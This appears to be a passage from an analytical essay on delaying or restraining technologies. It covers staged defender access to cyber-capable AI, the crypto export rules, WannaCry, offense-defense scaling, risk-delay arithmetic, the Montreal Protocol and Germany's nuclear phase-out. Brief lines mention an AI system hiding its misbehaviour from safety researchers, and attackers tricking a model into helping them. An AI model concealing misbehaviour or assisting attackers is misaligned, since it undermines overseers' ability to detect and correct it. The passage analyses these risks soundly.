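| Access now, no leak | month 9 | month 6 | 3 months |
| Access in month 6 | month 15 | month 6 | 9 months |
| Access now, with a four-month leak | month 9 | month 2 | 7 months |
| Everybody delayed by three months | month 12 | month 9 | 3 months |
| Only attackers delayed by three months | month 9 | month 9 | none |

The last two rows show two policies that both count as slowing down. Delaying everybody by three months postpones the exposure but doesn't shorten it, while delaying only the attackers removes it.

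Giving defenders early access to a capability is a bad bet if secrecy would have kept it from attackers for much longer. Suppose that without early access, defenders would receive the capability in month 6 and be ready in month 15, five months before attackers obtained it in month 20. Giving defenders access now would make them ready six months sooner, which they don't need. If the capability then leaked at once, attackers would have it twenty months sooner, and defenders would be exposed for nine months instead of none. The case for early access therefore depends on when attackers would obtain the capability without it, which is usually the hardest date to estimate.

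The example also treats the defenders as one group, but a large bank might need three months to prepare and a small hospital eighteen. If both get access now and attackers are ready in month 6, the bank is never exposed but the hospital is exposed for a year. Giving early access to the most skilled defenders protects the hospital only if their work reaches it, for instance through an automatic software update. A month of exposure is also more dangerous when thousands of people have the capability than when a single gang does.

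Cryptographers use similar arithmetic to prepare for quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. Sandberg calls the new, resistant encryption a clear example of differential technology development. The mathematician Michele Mosca adds the time needed to switch to the new encryption to the time the secrets must last, then compares the total with the time until such a computer exists. If the switch takes eight years, the secrets must last ten and the computer arrives in fifteen, an eavesdropper who recorded the last messages sent under the old system could read them three years too soon.

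### Export-grade cryptography

In the 1990s the United States deliberately held back strong encryption, a protective technology. Its export rules treated strong encryption much like a weapon, because the government feared that criminals and foreign states would use it to hide their communications. American companies could sell it at home, but exported versions generally had to use short keys. Netscape's exported browser had keys with 40 unknown bits, which gives about a trillion possibilities, against 128 bits in the domestic edition. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so the domestic keys were about 300 trillion trillion times harder to guess. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the exported version in eight days, using spare computer time at his institute.

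The rules delayed protection for ordinary users abroad far more than they delayed determined opponents. Sandberg notes that algorithms and code were too easy to copy for the controls to work, and that trade over the internet was growing. A criminal or a foreign ministry could write its own strong encryption or buy it from a company outside the United States, while someone who used the browser that came with their computer got the weak version.

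The United States relaxed most of the rules in 2000, but the weak options stayed in the software. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, which let an attacker force some secure connections to use the old export-grade keys. More than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted those keys. By then, anyone could break one in hours for about $100 of rented computing. In May another team announced Logjam, a related weakness in a different method of agreeing keys. It affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. Americans were exposed too, because their browsers and servers contained the same old code.

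It is hard to say how much harm this did. No public record links a disaster to FREAK or Logjam, and software companies repaired the main browsers quickly. The rules may also have helped American spies in the 1990s in ways that remain secret. Some of the blame belongs to programmers who left the obsolete options in place for fifteen years. The case is still good evidence that a restriction can do damage long after a government lifts it, and that the damage may fall on the people it was supposed to protect. It is not evidence about extinction, since nothing on that scale was at stake.

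A later case shows how much time defenders need even after they have a remedy. According to the Washington Post, the US National Security Agency used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years without telling the company. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. In May, criminals whom the United States later linked to North Korea used the tool to spread the WannaCry program to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The fix had been available for eight weeks, but many organisations had not installed it. If the agency had reported the flaw years earlier, most of those computers would probably have been safe, though the agency would have lost a valuable source of intelligence.

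### Giving defenders AI first

AI companies now face the same choice with models that are good at finding software flaws. They can release such a model to everyone, keep it to themselves, or give it to selected defenders first. The last option, staged access, makes sense only if the head start is long enough to be useful.

Open-weight models set a rough limit on that head start. Their developers publish the model's internal numbers, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and remove its safeguards. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If attackers have to wait for an open-weight equivalent and defenders need nine months, as in the example, defenders who get access to a closed model on the day of its release are exposed for two to five months.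 If they get access three months before release, they are exposed for at most two months. If they also have to wait for the open-weight model, they are exposed for the full nine months.

These figures are only as accurate as the estimate of the lag. An open-weight model can match a closed one on tests but be less useful in practice, which would give defenders more time. Attackers may gain the capability sooner by stealing a closed model or tricking it into helping them. The lag could also shrink if open-weight developers train their models on the outputs of closed ones, because releasing a closed model would then give away some of its capabilities.

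OpenAI has chosen staged access for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 the company classed it as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber security, the highest in its safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The version that OpenAI began to release two days later refuses advanced cyber requests, and the company plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. It is too early to know whether the testers' head start will improve security, which depends less on what they find than on how quickly others install the fixes. Buterin's worry about concentrated power also applies, since a private company decides who counts as a defender, and small organisations or poor countries may get access last.

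*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for letting defenders have dangerous capabilities. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and an attack could take months, so they concentrated on valuable targets and small organisations were fairly safe. AI makes each attempt cheap, so an attacker who tries thousands of targets can profit even if most attempts fail. Safeguards inside a model don't help once attackers control a copy of it. Zhuo and colleagues therefore want researchers to build offensive systems in closed, audited environments and use what they learn to train systems that can only defend.

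Their argument is convincing about safeguards on open-weight models but less so about the closed environments. A system built to attack is worth stealing, and the plan works only if the benefit to defenders outweighs the harm from leaks. They also call AI-driven attacks inevitable, which makes the timing of those attacks look fixed. If stricter rules on open-weight releases could delay them by a year, the balance of benefit and harm would change.

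In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest in which automated systems searched widely used open-source software for planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws. These results show that machines can shorten defenders' search and repair work, and today's models are much stronger than those used in the contest more than a year ago. But search and repair are only part of the nine months, and the contest did not test other parts, such as persuading a hospital to restart its equipment.

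AI may soon change how fast both protective and dangerous technologies develop. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) ask what happens as AI takes over more of AI research. If it speeds up forecasting of attacks more than weapons development, defenders gain at every stage. But safety research may be harder to automate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, especially if a system hides its misbehaviour. Human institutions may not speed up at all. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track whether their safety researchers gain as much from AI as their other researchers. These figures would help show whether protective or dangerous technology is advancing faster, but would provide little information about whether institutions such as hospitals are speeding up too.

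### When defence makes matters worse

Giving defenders faster access to technology helps only if better defence lowers the risk. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was based on the view that defence against long-range missiles might raise it. The treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only two defence sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each.

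The reasoning rests on deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles, and one country builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield is almost useless against a full attack, because 900 missiles get through. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the enemy's missiles, the shield can stop all of the remaining 100. The shield therefore protects its owner much better if the owner starts the war than if it suffers a surprise attack. This gives the other side reason to build more missiles, or to fire early in a crisis before it loses them. Nielsen mentions the same objection to Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme of the 1980s.

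Nobody can say with confidence how much the treaty reduced the risk. It did not end the arms race, since both countries kept adding warheads for more than a decade after signing it, but they might have added even more without it. Neither country rushed to strike first when the treaty ended, but in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal. American supporters of missile defence reply that a small shield can protect against an accidental launch or a country with few missiles. Both arguments may be right, since the effect of a shield depends on its size and on the enemy's arsenal.

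Staged access to AI could raise a similar problem. If one government can secure its networks months before its rivals can, it may feel freer to attack theirs. A head start that protects against criminals could therefore look threatening to another state. This is a reason to share fixes for security flaws widely, even when the tool that found the flaws stays secret.

Some defensive research also creates the danger it studies. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory. He died before a trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. An influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 was almost identical to strains from around 1950, and many virologists suspect that it escaped from a laboratory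 or a vaccine trial. Researchers who make pathogens more transmissible to learn which natural strains are a threat take a similar risk, possibly on a much larger scale.

Such research may itself start the attackers' clock. A dangerous strain that nature might not have produced for a century exists as soon as the researchers succeed, and the published method may spread even if the strain never escapes. Sandberg suggests working instead on vaccines that protect against a whole family of pathogens. These would help against both natural and engineered strains, and their developers often don't need to create the worst member of the family first. Protective technology is safest to speed up when testing it doesn't require creating a new weapon, and this is a better guide than the label "defensive".

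### How the balance changes with scale

Whether a technology favours attack or defence can depend on how much both sides invest in the conflict. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examine this in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). In their simple models of land invasions and of attacks on software, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker while the level is low and helps the defender once it is high enough. A small army cannot guard a long border, so an invader can find a gap. When the defenders have enough soldiers to cover the whole border, the gaps disappear.

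For software, the pattern follows from a little probability. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them with equally good tools. Defenders repair whatever they find, and attackers need just one flaw that the defenders missed. If each side has a probability p of finding any given flaw, the chance that attackers end up with at least one usable flaw is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

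| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that attackers have a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

Even when attackers and defenders are equally skilled at finding flaws, how well the attackers do depends on how skilled both sides are. With poor tools, attackers rarely find any flaws. With middling tools, each side finds many that the other misses, which greatly helps the attackers. With very good tools, defenders find nearly all of them, leaving attackers few to exploit.

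This is another reason a slowdown can either raise or lower risk. A civilisation with poor tools is safer if it stays at that level, but one already in the middle of the curve may be safer if it moves on quickly, provided that defenders keep up, because a pause would leave it at the most dangerous level. Nobody knows where today's software is on this curve, and different programs are probably at different points. A browser with a large security team may be near the safe end while the controller of a water pump is still in the middle.

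The safe end also depends on people installing the repairs. If both sides find 99% of flaws, but a computer is missing repairs for 5% of the flaws that defenders find, the attackers' chance of having a usable flaw on it rises from 9.5% to about 46%. Beyond a certain point, faster updates help more than better tools for finding flaws, and a policy that gives defenders early access but ignores old equipment would miss most of the benefit.

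Defenders may never be able to close off every biological threat the way they might fix every flaw in a program. A program has a limited number of flaws, and a company can send the same repair to every copy overnight. Nobody can update the human body that way, and there are too many possible pathogens for defenders to work through one by one. Even a vaccine that scientists design in days needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Some defences, such as cleaner indoor air and good protective masks, avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on identifying the pathogen. Governments can build these up before an attack, and they are of little use to an attacker, so there is little reason to hold them back.

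## How can an intervention be compared with what would happen without it?

Most restraints are harder to judge than a delay to cleaner indoor air would be. A moratorium on one type of experiment may prevent an accident, but it may also delay a vaccine and send researchers abroad. Its value depends on all of these effects.

### The steps of a comparison

Suppose a government is considering a moratorium on experiments that make animal viruses more transmissible. It could use seven steps to compare what would happen with the moratorium and without it.

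1. State exactly what stops, where and for how long. Ending public grants in one country for three years is a very different policy from a permanent worldwide ban.
2. Describe the world without the intervention, which would not stand still either. Laboratories might have tightened their rules anyway, or a cheaper method might have let hundreds more of them do the same work.
3. List what would replace the stopped activity. Researchers may move abroad, find private money or turn to safer vaccine work.
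4. Estimate the changes in state risk, transition risk and protection separately, since a fall in one can mask a rise in another.
5. Say what happens when the restraint ends. The work may resume where it stopped, jump ahead or never restart.
6. Give a range for each estimate.
7. Find the assumption that flips the sign, meaning the one whose plausible values include some that make the restraint helpful and others that make it harmful.

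People comparing outcomes can easily overlook what happens when a restraint ends. McAleese gives the example of delaying superintelligent AI while computers keep getting cheaper. When the delay ends, many more organisations can afford to build it, including some too small to have a safety team. He calls this surplus of cheap computing power a hardware overhang, and thinks it could cancel part of the delay's benefit.

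### A one-year delay

The numbers in this example are invented. Introducing a new technology carries a one-time 5% risk of existential catastrophe. A year of safety work would cut that risk by a tenth, to 4.5%. Until the technology arrives, the civilisation also faces a 0.1% risk each year from other sources, which the technology would end if its introduction went well.

Without a delay, the chance of survival is 95%. With a one-year delay, the civilisation has to survive the year and then the introduction, so its chance is 0.999 × 0.955, or about 95.4%. The delay raises the chance of survival by about 0.4 percentage points.

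The break-even rule is that a delay lowers the total risk if

one-time risk × fraction removed by safety work > standing hazard during the delay

In the example, the left side is 0.5% and the right side is 0.1%. The delay would break even if a year of safety work cut the 5% one-time risk by only 2%, or 0.1 percentage points. (The exact figure is slightly lower because the risks multiply.) A standing hazard of 0.1% a year is much higher than most expert estimates of the extinction risk from existing technology. If the hazard were 0.01% a year, safety work would need to remove only 0.2% of the one-time risk.

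The standing hazard counts against delay only because the technology would have ended it. If the hazard would continue even with the technology, the civilisation faces it that year whether or not it delays, and any useful safety work justifies the delay. In a general slowdown, the whole hazard counts against delay, because whatever might end it also arrives a year later.

The rule also shows when to stop waiting. If each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining one-time risk, the best delay is about fifteen years, which halves the total risk to 2.5%. By then the one-time risk is down to about 1%, so another year of work would remove about as much risk as the standing hazard adds in a year.

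McAleese applies similar reasoning to superintelligent AI. In 2022, he guessed that a system built immediately would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. He put the state risk from nature, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics at about 0.003% a year, so a year's delay would remove roughly 300 times as much risk as it added. Including other dangerous future technologies narrows the margin. Using Ord's estimates, he puts their combined risk at about 8% over the century. If that risk is spread evenly, it adds about 0.08% a year, and a year's delay would still remove about twelve times as much risk as it added. McAleese warns that the answer could reverse if those technologies prove more dangerous than AI, and he describes his two guesses about AI as very uncertain.

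### When somebody else carries on

Both calculations apply only if the delay binds everybody. Suppose instead that in the invented example there is a 60% chance that a less careful rival introduces the technology on the original date, and that the risk of catastrophe is then 6%. If the rival doesn't appear, the total risk with the delay is about 4.6%, as before. The average risk with the delay is 0.4 × 4.6% + 0.6 × 6%, or about 5.44%. The risk without the delay was 5%, so the delay now increases it by about 0.44 percentage points.

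The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the effect of the delay on the chance of survival, in percentage points.

| Assumption | Low value | Effect | High value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing hazard per year | 0.01% | −0.40 | 0.2% | −0.48 |
| Share of risk removed by a year of safety work | 2% | −0.60 | 20% | −0.24 |
| Chance that the rival arrives on time | 10% | +0.26 | 80% | −0.72 |
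| Risk if the rival goes first | 5% | +0.16 | 8% | −1.64 |

Within these ranges, better estimates of the standing hazard or of safety work would not change whether the delay helps, but better information about the rival could. With the other values unchanged, the delay helps if the chance of a rival arriving on time is below about 29%, or if the rival's risk is below about 5.3%. A government considering this delay should therefore focus on finding out who else is working on the technology and how careful they are.

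This problem is generally called leakage, the share of a restrained activity that moves to people or places outside the restraint. Suppose a country bans 100 dangerous experiments a year and 40 of them move abroad, so leakage is 40%. If the foreign laboratories are equally safe, the ban removes 60% of the danger. If each experiment is 2.5 times as dangerous abroad, the ban removes none of the danger, because 40% × 2.5 = 100%. If the experiments are more dangerous than that, the ban increases the danger. High leakage therefore weakens a restraint, but the restraint does net harm only if the activity also becomes more dangerous when it moves.

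Counting everything that happens outside the restraint can overestimate leakage. If foreign laboratories would have done 30 of those 40 experiments anyway, in addition to the 100 at home, only ten have leaked. Leakage can also be negative. Laboratories that mostly copy a leader's published results will slow down when the leader does, and other governments may adopt the same rule once one government has shown that it works.

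### Preventing and postponing

Even a restraint without leakage may only postpone a technology. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding and bans can change which capabilities come first. But as instruments and general understanding improve, a neglected technology becomes easier to develop, until a tiny effort is enough or somebody reaches the same capability another way.

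If the conjecture is true, a ban on one line of research can at most delay the resulting capability while the rest of science continues. In the invented example without a rival, preventing the technology would avoid a 5% risk, whereas postponing it by a year would reduce that risk by 0.4 percentage points. Crediting a one-year delay with the full five points would overstate its benefit about twelvefold.

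Bostrom doesn't claim that the conjecture must be true. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult ever to reach, or people might continue with science and still never develop a particular technology. The conjecture is also about what people will be able to do, and they may choose not to do it. It doesn't include a date either. A ban that postpones a weapon for three centuries is as good as prevention for somebody who cares only about the next two, and a defence may have made the weapon harmless by the time it is built.

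Preventing a protective technology can increase risk. In the example, a civilisation that gave up the technology permanently, and found no other way to end the standing hazard, would have run a total risk of more than 5% after about 51 years.

The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that people could separate dangerous research from useful research, because the two lie so close together. He thought secrecy could keep military science apart from open science for perhaps five years. The economist Matt Clancy replies in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) that a few years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society.

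### Risk against risk

Researchers in law and public health have long studied policies that create new dangers. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) collected case studies from medicine and environmental regulation. They use "target risk" for the danger a policy is meant to reduce and "countervailing risk" for a danger it increases. According to Esty's 1996 review of the book, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, they distinguish four kinds of trade-off.

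In a risk offset, some of the target risk comes back. American fuel-economy rules made cars cheaper to run, so people drove more. In a risk substitution, the same people face a different danger, as when the same rules led manufacturers to build smaller cars that protected people less in a crash. A risk transfer moves the same danger to other people, for example when a well-organised town keeps out an incinerator and a poorer town gets it. A risk transformation creates a different danger for different people. Removing asbestos from an office may protect the staff from cancer but injure the workers who take it out.

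Existential risks don't fit these categories neatly, because they affect everybody. When a virus laboratory moves abroad, its old neighbours are safer from a local accident but no safer from a pandemic that could end civilisation. Leakage that would be a risk transfer for an ordinary hazard is therefore a risk offset for an existential one, and a country can't protect itself just by sending the work elsewhere.

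Graham and Wiener think that regulators often ignore countervailing risks because these risks are outside their legal duties or affect people who have no voice in the decision. A biosafety agency, for example, will be blamed for an escaped virus but probably not for a vaccine that nobody developed. Their main advice is to "treat the 'whole patient'", which Esty finds too abstract to be useful. He prefers a proposal by the American judge Stephen Breyer for a small group of experts with authority across agencies. Such a group would be well placed to make the comparison described here, but its mistakes would affect every agency at once.

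People can also give countervailing risks too much weight. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, points out that workers who clean up toxic waste would have faced some danger in other jobs, so only the extra danger counts against the clean-up. He also suspects that critics of regulation exaggerate some of these trade-offs. He thinks that three decades of American risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm, although this was hard to test because it was hard to model a different regulatory history.

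Wiener also suggests looking for policies that reduce both risks at once, which he calls "risk-superior". American regulators reported in 1997 that passenger airbags had saved 164 lives but killed 32 children. Weaker airbags would have killed fewer children but saved fewer adults, whereas a "smart" airbag could do better on both counts. Extra funding could similarly be better than a delay. If it produced a year's worth of safety work before the original date, the one-time risk in the example would fall to 4.5% without another year of standing hazard. A restraint should therefore be better than the best available alternative, not just better than inaction.

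### Pausing all of science for a year

Clancy's paper also gives the fullest worked comparison of a slowdown with what would happen without it. He compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year and then resumes. He weighs the health and income that science brings against the danger that it will let small groups engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. He assumes in his baseline that this danger begins in about fifteen years and that the pause postpones it by one year. He calls the dangerous period the "time of perils", using the term more narrowly than Ord or Sagan.

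The benefits of science take much longer to arrive than the dangers. Clancy estimates that a discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology, which then takes another 54 years to reach the average person in the world. An engineered virus could spread worldwide within weeks or months. He also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so radically, for instance through AI, that past trends no longer apply. Benefits 74 years away therefore count for much less than early dangers.

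He introduces the calculation with a parent who can postpone the danger by a year. Let d be the extra chance that the child dies in that year. A child who dies will have no children, so the year of science costs 2d lifetimes, counting the child's and the grandchild's. The grandchild gains about 0.125% of a lifetime's wellbeing from higher income and 0.261% from a longer life. The costs and benefits are equal when

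d = (0.125% + 0.261%) / 2 ≈ 0.2%

In Clancy's fuller models, the break-even point is 0.13% or 0.15%, depending on how he treats health. He compares these figures with forecasts from the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts answered the relevant questions. He had to infer yearly risks from their answers about longer periods.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
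|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of death per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Extra chance of extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| The pause wins if the long-run future is worth more than | 19,000–91,000 years | 95–472 years |

If we count only deaths and leave out extinction, continuing with science is the better choice on both sets of forecasts. The experts' figure is equivalent to a pandemic that kills as many people as Covid-19 did in 2021, about every two and a half years. Even deaths at that rate would remove less than a third of the benefit of science.

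Extinction changes the answer because it also destroys the future beyond the period that Clancy models. He measures this future in years of the total wellbeing of everyone alive today. By his figures, with more realistic assumptions about health, a year of science is worth about eight to eleven days of the world's present wellbeing. The pause gives up that benefit but avoids one year of extra extinction risk. For the pause to be the better choice, the future must be worth about 19,000 years on the superforecasters' figure of 1 in 625,000 for that risk, but only 95 years on the experts' figure of 1 in 4,375.

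Most of the difference comes from the extinction forecasts, which differ by a factor of about 143. Clancy prefers the superforecasters' figures. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers, which suggests they understood the opposing arguments, tended to give lower extinction risks. Those most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of disasters such as asteroid impacts, which looks like general pessimism. In an earlier study, experts' middle estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, when apparently only one took place.

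These are reasonable grounds for leaning towards the superforecasters, but they don't justify much confidence in a figure of 1 in 625,000. A single attack is very little evidence, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years. The forecasts also predate today's AI models, which may make biological weapons easier to build.

The result also depends on whether a pause would postpone the danger. If the necessary discoveries have already been published and only better AI is needed to use them, stopping science gives up its benefits without delaying the danger. Faster science might also end the dangerous period sooner. Clancy points to the surge in research on AIDS and Covid-19 as evidence that scientists respond quickly to new threats. On his assumptions, though, the dangerous period lasts about fifty years, so a programme that started it a year early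 would have to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2% to compensate. He guesses that a year's worth of better science would cut it by only 0.26%.

Clancy gives a 25% chance that the experts are right, a 50% chance that it isn't too late for a pause to matter, and a 50% chance that faster science can't shorten the dangerous period. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He concludes that faster science is very probably good, and that funders should usually treat speeding it up and reducing its dangers as separate goals.

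Even a 6% chance matters when extinction is at stake. Six per cent of the experts' extinction risk is about 0.0014% a year, nearly nine times the superforecasters' figure. On that basis, the pause would be the better choice if the future were worth more than roughly 2,000 years of present wellbeing. Faster science might also prevent extinction, which counts against the pause, but Clancy declines to combine the two effects because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. His caution is understandable, but it means that his recommendation rests on judgement as well as on the model.

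Clancy's pause is a thought experiment that assumes no leakage and does not single out dangerous branches of science. A selective delay could keep most of the benefits lost under his pause, so his results are a poor guide to narrower restraints.

### Choosing what to count

How much the future is worth depends partly on how long humanity will last. Clancy mentions the economist Tyler Cowen's view that a population of about ten billion will survive for centuries but not for 50,000 years. On that view, the experts' forecasts could justify a pause but the superforecasters' probably couldn't. The future's worth also depends on whether future wellbeing counts for less than present wellbeing. If we discount it by 1.1% a year, the lowest long-run rate in the American government's 2023 guidance, Clancy's formula makes a future like our own worth about 130 years. In his realistic version, that is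 enough for the experts' forecasts to justify a pause, but in his simpler one it isn't.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counts every future life equally instead of discounting later ones. He first presents an argument that seems to overwhelmingly favour speed. Our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

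But extinction would lose all of those lives, while a delay loses only the first few. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, the same as the expected loss from a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction. Bostrom therefore advises utilitarians to minimise existential risk and care very little about speed. His phrase "astronomical waste" originally meant the loss from delay, though according to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers often use it for the loss from extinction.

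Anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument can ignore the income and health benefits in Clancy's model, and the pause is then better on either set of forecasts. But this is only because the pause in Clancy's basic model always lowers the risk of extinction. If stopping science also delayed the defences that would end the danger, the pause might raise that risk, and the argument would count just as strongly against it. By Bostrom's argument, even a tiny effect on existential risk matters enormously, but we still have to work out whether a pause would raise or lower the risk.

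To calculate how much delay a reduction in risk is worth, Bostrom also assumes that humanity can become almost perfectly safe, which Thorstad doubts. With a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would be worth a delay of only ten years.

The result changes again for people who care only about those who are alive now or who will exist anyway. Bostrom writes that, for them, extinction is terrible because it cuts lives short, by perhaps 40 years on average, not because it prevents future people from existing. They also have a reason to want faster development, since new medicine could save people who would otherwise die waiting for it. In the invented example without a rival, a one-year delay raises the chance of survival by 0.4 percentage points, which saves about 32 million of today's 8 billion people on average. If the technology would have prevented more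 than about half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, the delay would cause more deaths among people alive today than it prevented.

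## What followed when technologies were restrained in the past?

We can make the same comparison for past restraints using real evidence instead of invented numbers. Atmospheric scientists have simulated a world without the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and economists have estimated what would have happened if Germany and Japan had kept their nuclear reactors running. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for the main restraints on dangerous biology, so we have to judge those from what stopped, what carried on and what people later learned about the danger.

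### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, release chlorine and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs. They later tightened the rules, and rich countries had almost stopped making CFCs by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that 197 states have ratified the protocol and none has withdrawn.

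Industry had replacements within a few years. Refrigerator makers moved to related gases that did much less harm to ozone, and later to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do almost none. Electronics companies found they could clean circuit boards with water. The handful of chemical companies that made most of the world's CFCs could expect to sell the replacements. Rich countries also paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch. Treaty members could not trade CFCs with non-members, so a manufacturer gained little by moving abroad.

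Scientists estimate what the treaty achieved by running climate models of a "world avoided" in which CFC use keeps growing. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* reviews several of these studies. In one, Morgenstern and colleagues let chlorine in the stratosphere reach 9 parts per billion by 2030, more than twice its actual peak. In another, Newman and colleagues let chlorine grow by 3% a year until 2065, when about two thirds of the world's ozone was gone in the simulation.

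*Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* (McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues, 2019) checked two such models against instruments on the ground. According to *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*, the test used 17 sites from the Arctic to the South Pole, most of them with clean air. Ultraviolet levels changed little between 1996 and 2018, as the models had predicted for a world with the treaty. Without the treaty, according to the models, levels outside the polar regions would have risen by 10% to 20% from the early 1990s. The measurements are good evidence that the models get the chemistry right, but they can't show how much CFC the world would have used without the treaty.

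*Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate* reports the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates of the disease that extra ultraviolet light would have caused among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. On these estimates, the treaty should prevent 11 million melanomas, 432 million cases of more common and less dangerous skin cancers, and 2.3 million deaths. *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health* notes that these figures assume no change in people's behaviour in the sun, screening for skin cancer, or the population's mix of skin types. Without the treaty, people who burned in minutes would surely have stayed indoors more, which would have prevented some of the cancers but been a serious loss in itself.

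CFCs also trap heat, and estimates of the climate benefit of restricting them depend heavily on the baseline. *Young People's Burden* (2016) projects that the decline of these gases will reduce the heat trapped by the atmosphere by 0.23 watts per square metre this century, or roughly 0.2°C of warming. That figure compares the future with the present, whereas Paul Young and colleagues compared a future with the treaty to one without it. In 2021 they estimated that continued growth in CFCs would have added about 2.5°C of warming by 2100, partly because ultraviolet light would have damaged plants that absorb carbon dioxide.

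The HFCs that replaced CFCs are strong greenhouse gases. According to *Young People's Burden*, their uncontrolled growth might have added as much as 0.2 watts per square metre of climate forcing, almost cancelling the reduction from CFCs. Governments agreed in 2016 to phase HFCs down as well.

All the largest benefits depend on the assumed growth in CFC use. At 3% a year, use grows about tenfold between 1987 and 2065, but at 1% a year it only doubles. Governments would probably also have acted at some point in those eighty years as the ozone layer disappeared. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty. A more realistic alternative is a later and weaker agreement, though nobody knows how much later. The treaty would still look very good by comparison, because CFCs stay in the air for decades and even a ten-year delay would have done lasting damage.

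### Germany's nuclear reactors

Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power before 2011. In March of that year, an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and huge anti-nuclear protests followed in Germany. The German government had recently decided to run its newest reactors into the 2030s, but within months of the meltdown it closed eight of the country's seventeen reactors. It closed two more by 2017 and the last three in 2023.

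In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the effects of the phase-out up to 2017. They used a machine-learning model, trained on hourly records of electricity demand, fuel prices, weather and power-plant output, to predict how much each plant would have generated if the closed reactors had kept running. They estimated that the phase-out lowered nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal filled more than half the gap, and most of the rest came from imports and gas.

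Burning more fossil fuel put more soot, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides into the air. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that this killed about 1,100 more people a year, a loss they value at $8.7 billion. They estimate that climate damage added $1.8 billion a year and higher running costs added $1.6 billion, while fewer accidents and less radioactive waste saved only $0.2 billion. The net cost comes to about $12.2 billion a year.

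They also estimated the deaths using air-quality monitors near power plants, and got a loss of $4.3 billion instead of $8.7 billion. They call the two results "remarkably consistent", which overstates the agreement, since one is about twice the other. The results differ partly because the second method counts only people who live within 20 kilometres of a plant, while fine soot travels much further.

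The final version of the study, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022), lowered the estimated cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. According to *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022), this version uses data up to 2019, and coal and imports were still filling most of the gap left by nuclear power by then, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

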